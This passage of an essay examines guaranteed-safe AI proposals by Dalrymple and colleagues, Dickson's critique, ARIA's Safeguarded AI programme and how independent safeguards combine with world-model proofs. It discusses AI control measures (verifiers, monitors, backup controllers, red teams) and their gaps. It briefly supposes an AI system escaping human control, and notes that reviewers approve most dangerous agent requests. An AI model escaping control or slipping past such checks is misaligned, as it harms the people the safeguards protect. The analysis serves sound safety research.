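Guaranteed-safe AI can therefore avoid a sole arbiter for the harms that its safeguards and refusals cover. To do so, the AI system has to give up useful work, and the loss may be small at a reactor and very large elsewhere.

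### Could the world model be good enough by itself?

An operator who won't give up those actions has to rely on the world model. Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats involve people and living things, which are too complex to model precisely in the near future. Even a correct model would need detailed data about the starting state of whatever it models. He cites a Google project that spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

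Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They suggest inferring the missing facts from data and treating the uncertainty conservatively, contrary to Dickson's complaint that they propose no solution. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't show that the data will be good enough.

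They also think a world model can contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier can require safety under all of them. This suits a self-driving car, whose developer can assume that a pedestrian might move in any direction at up to running speed. It suits persuasion much less, because almost any message could be followed by a terrible decision. A verifier that allowed for everything a reader might do would therefore block almost every message.

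Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so the world must be predictable enough for people to build an accurate model too. This argument has some force for deliberate takeovers, but an AI system can cause an accident without predicting it. The knowledge that makes an AI system's plans work might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability.

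Dickson also says that most proponents expect proofs of a zero failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. This overstates the position of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. A commenter on the essay similarly thinks that Dickson fairly criticises the more extreme claims of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who advocate provably safe systems, but wrongly treats Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal as essentially the same.

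Both sides of this dispute favor a portfolio of approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues call for one, and Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he values one and likes formal verification, but that many papers substantially over-claim. Zheng and colleagues, who work on vehicles and robots, recommend treating symbolic world models as boundaries for assurance "rather than unquestionable ground truth", and pair these models with a separate monitor and a verified safe controller.

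### Four cases

How much an operator must give up depends on whether someone can measure the danger, whether someone can cap it, and whether a fallback exists. The table compares four uses of guaranteed-safe AI.

| Case | Safeguards apart from the world model | What the operator gives up | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Temperature monitor and quench, rupture disk, limit to tested conditions | Untested recipes | Unknown impurities in the product |
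| Power-grid balancing | Frequency relays, fixed reserves, limits on each plant's output | Some of the cheapest schedules | Errors in a shared network map, slow shortages |
| DNA synthesis orders | List of known pathogens, customer checks, refusal of unfamiliar sequences | Much new research | New dangerous sequences, if the company accepts unfamiliar ones |
| Open-ended internet agent | Sandbox, permitted sites and commands, spending limits | Most of its independence | Harm through permitted messages and code |

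The reactor is the easiest case because its danger is in one place, instruments can measure it and a quench can stop it. A staged approach works even for slow corrosion, because inspectors can measure the vessel's wall after every hundred batches. The hardest harm to cover is one that leaves the plant with the product. For example, an unusual schedule might create a toxic impurity that laboratory tests of each batch could miss, because they find only the impurities they are designed to detect.

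#### The grid

ARIA (2024) named grid balancing as a possible use when it launched its Safeguarded AI programme. An AI system would decide how much power each plant should supply. A local instrument can detect a shortage on a national grid because the frequency of the current falls everywhere when demand exceeds supply. Relays can then disconnect some customers without relying on a forecast.

The speed of the fall depends on the energy stored in the rotation of large turbines. If the grid runs at frequency $f_0$, the turbines store energy $E$ and supply falls short by $\Delta P$, the frequency initially falls at the rate

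$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Suppose a 50-hertz grid stores 150 gigawatt-seconds and a bad schedule leaves it 1.5 gigawatts short. The frequency falls by $50 \times 1.5 / 300 = 0.25$ hertz per second, so the relays have about four seconds before it drops by 1 hertz.

The AI system can shorten that time without changing the relays. Solar power stores no rotational energy, so if the system's schedule replaces enough turbines with solar to halve the stored energy, the time falls from four seconds to two. The operator therefore needs a fixed minimum for stored energy that the world model cannot lower.

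Relays can also spread a blackout. When one disconnects an overloaded line, the current moves to other lines and may overload them too. Operators guard against this by requiring that the grid be able to survive the loss of any single line or plant. But they need a map of the network to check this, and the world model may use the same map. Dalrymple's original plan for the ARIA programme mentioned the need to update such models as people install rooftop solar panels. If the map leaves out the new panels, a bad schedule could pass both the world model and the check.

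The relays also can't detect a shortage that builds up slowly. A schedule could empty the country's energy stores shortly before a cold week while the frequency remained normal. A fixed minimum reserve would guard against this, but it would leave some cheap energy unused.

#### Orders for synthetic DNA

Dickson and the reader who replied to him are each right about a different proposal for DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The reader replied that a screening system only has to answer narrower questions about whether somebody is making something harmful.

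Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of screening. The first is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires no simulation of a body. The second is an AI system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to keep the risk of harmful applications below a conservative limit for any sequence. Dickson's criticism applies to the second.

A company can check DNA orders against a list of known pathogens and verify who its customers are without relying on the world model. An order for a new dangerous sequence from an apparently legitimate customer could pass both checks. Human biologists could review it, but they would rely on much of the same science as the model. Acting in stages doesn't help, because once the DNA has left the company, somebody could use it to make an organism that reproduces.

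The remaining option is for the company to refuse any sequence that doesn't closely resemble a well-studied harmless one. This would prevent the world model from approving a new kind of sequence by itself, but the company would also have to reject many of the orders that make synthetic DNA useful for research. It would also need a reliable definition of "closely", since a small change to a sequence can sometimes alter what it does.

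#### The open-ended agent

An agent that can use the internet freely is the hardest case. A sandbox, a list of permitted sites and a spending limit can all work without the world model. They restrict the agent's resources and contacts, but the harm may come from what it says to the people it is allowed to contact.

Dickson gives the example of checking whether a chatbot's answer could spread misinformation. The recipient might post the answer online, use it in a political speech or email it to anyone, so the developer can't know whose minds to model. Even a real photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context.

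Software has a similar problem. A series of ordinary requests from an agent might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's server. To prove that this won't happen, the developer would need a model of every server the agent might reach.

If the operator blocks every action that lacks an independent safeguard, the agent might still read permitted pages, run code in a sandbox and draft messages for people to send. Such an agent could be very useful, but it would no longer be open-ended. If the operator allows actions without independent safeguards, the world model remains the sole arbiter for some harms. Requiring human approval for each message would change this only if reviewers caught the model's mistakes, and evidence from coding agents suggests that people approve most dangerous requests.

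### What happened to ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million programme was the most direct attempt to build such a system. Dalrymple's original plan for the programme, which Ammann now directs, was for one group of AI models to help experts write a world model and a safety specification. Other models would search for proofs, and a further training process would produce a controller that was easy to verify. Teams of people would audit the world model because it would be the ground truth for the proofs and the "root of trust" for certification.

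The plan also included a backup policy that would take over if the verifier could not prove the main one safe. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. It would not have helped if the verifier wrongly approved the main policy, because a successful proof would not trigger the switch. For that case, the plan relied on a monitor that would look for signs that the real environment differed from the model.

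Dalrymple also chose test areas that scientists already understood in principle, could measure in detail and could predict without knowing the starting conditions extremely precisely. These criteria fit the reactor and much of the grid but exclude many of the harms in the sceptic's argument. Even complete success would therefore have been weak evidence about an open-ended agent.

ARIA never ran the full test. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

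In 2026 the programme also dropped its planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to Ammann's programme page, the aim had been to show a much safer way to deploy AI than general access through a chat interface. Rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann became director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

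The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's team funds more than 20 theory projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's current applied call invites "Blue Teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. A separate red team then attacks each verified system. The award is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per Blue Team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

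The red team can reveal errors that the proofs cannot. Each proof assumes a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, but real attackers may do things it leaves out. If the red team breaks in that way, the developers learn that a valid proof was not enough. Because this check happens before deployment, it reduces the number of wrong approvals but doesn't limit the harm from those that remain.

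Software security is also well suited to proofs. Ammann cites an American defence research programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But a secure program has a much narrower specification than an AI system that must avoid harming people by any route. Successfully verifying a firewall wouldn't show that a gatekeeper could assess all the ways an AI system might harm people.

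Ammann recognises that even with proofs, people must take a great deal on trust. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she expects people to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions, and her programme is developing tools to help auditors find hidden assumptions. She still hopes to extend the work to physical systems. One of her designs has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together.

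### How to state a combined guarantee

When safeguards provide part of the protection, the guarantee should specify what has to go wrong before harm can occur. Let $M$ mean that the world model covers everything relevant that happens during the period of the guarantee. If the proof limits the probability of harm to $\delta$ when $M$ is true, the proof alone supports only

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + P(\text{not } M)$$

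Now add an independent safeguard, and let $B$ mean that its own assumptions hold. For the monitor at the reactor, $B$ means that the mixture heats up by at most 2 °C a second, the sensor is within 3 °C of the true temperature, and the quench works within 10 seconds. If the safeguard always prevents the harm when $B$ is true, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + P(\text{not } M \text{ and not } B)$$

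A safety proof alone protects people only if the world model is right. Adding an independent safeguard also protects them when the model is wrong, as long as the safeguard's assumptions are right.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.0001, the world model has a 5% chance of being wrong in a relevant way during the year, and the safeguard's assumptions have a 1% chance of failing. With the proof alone, the bound is 0.0501. Adding the safeguard lowers it to 0.0101, even if nobody can show that the world model and the safeguard fail independently, because a joint failure can't be more likely than a failure of the safeguard. If they do fail independently, the bound falls to 0.0006.

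The developer has to prove the safeguard's part of the certificate from the safeguard's own assumptions. If the certificate for a controller, a monitor and a backup relies on one world model, an error in that model can invalidate all three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a better design for a self-driving car, in which the backup has a smaller safety specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the road. Weaker assumptions are more likely to remain true when the main model is wrong.

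For the reactor, the guarantee could be that the mixture will stay below 200 °C this year, except with probability 0.0001. This would hold unless the world model is wrong about an approved batch and the heating rate, sensor or quench is also outside its stated limits. A regulator can challenge each part of this guarantee separately. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such scrutiny a major benefit of their approach, because outsiders can dispute assumptions that a developer has written down.

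The proof is still useful when there is also a safeguard, because it keeps dangerous batches from reaching the monitor, which would have to quench them and might sometimes fail. But the numerical guarantee now depends partly on measurements of a valve and a sensor, so the developer shouldn't present all of it as a mathematical proof.

Each harm needs its own statement, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. A company that screens DNA orders could give a strong guarantee for the pathogens on its list and a much weaker one for new sequences. The developer of an agent that is allowed to send any message to anyone has no $B$ against harm through persuasion. The bound for that harm is still $\delta + P(\text{not } M)$, and nobody has a credible figure for $P(\text{not } M)$.
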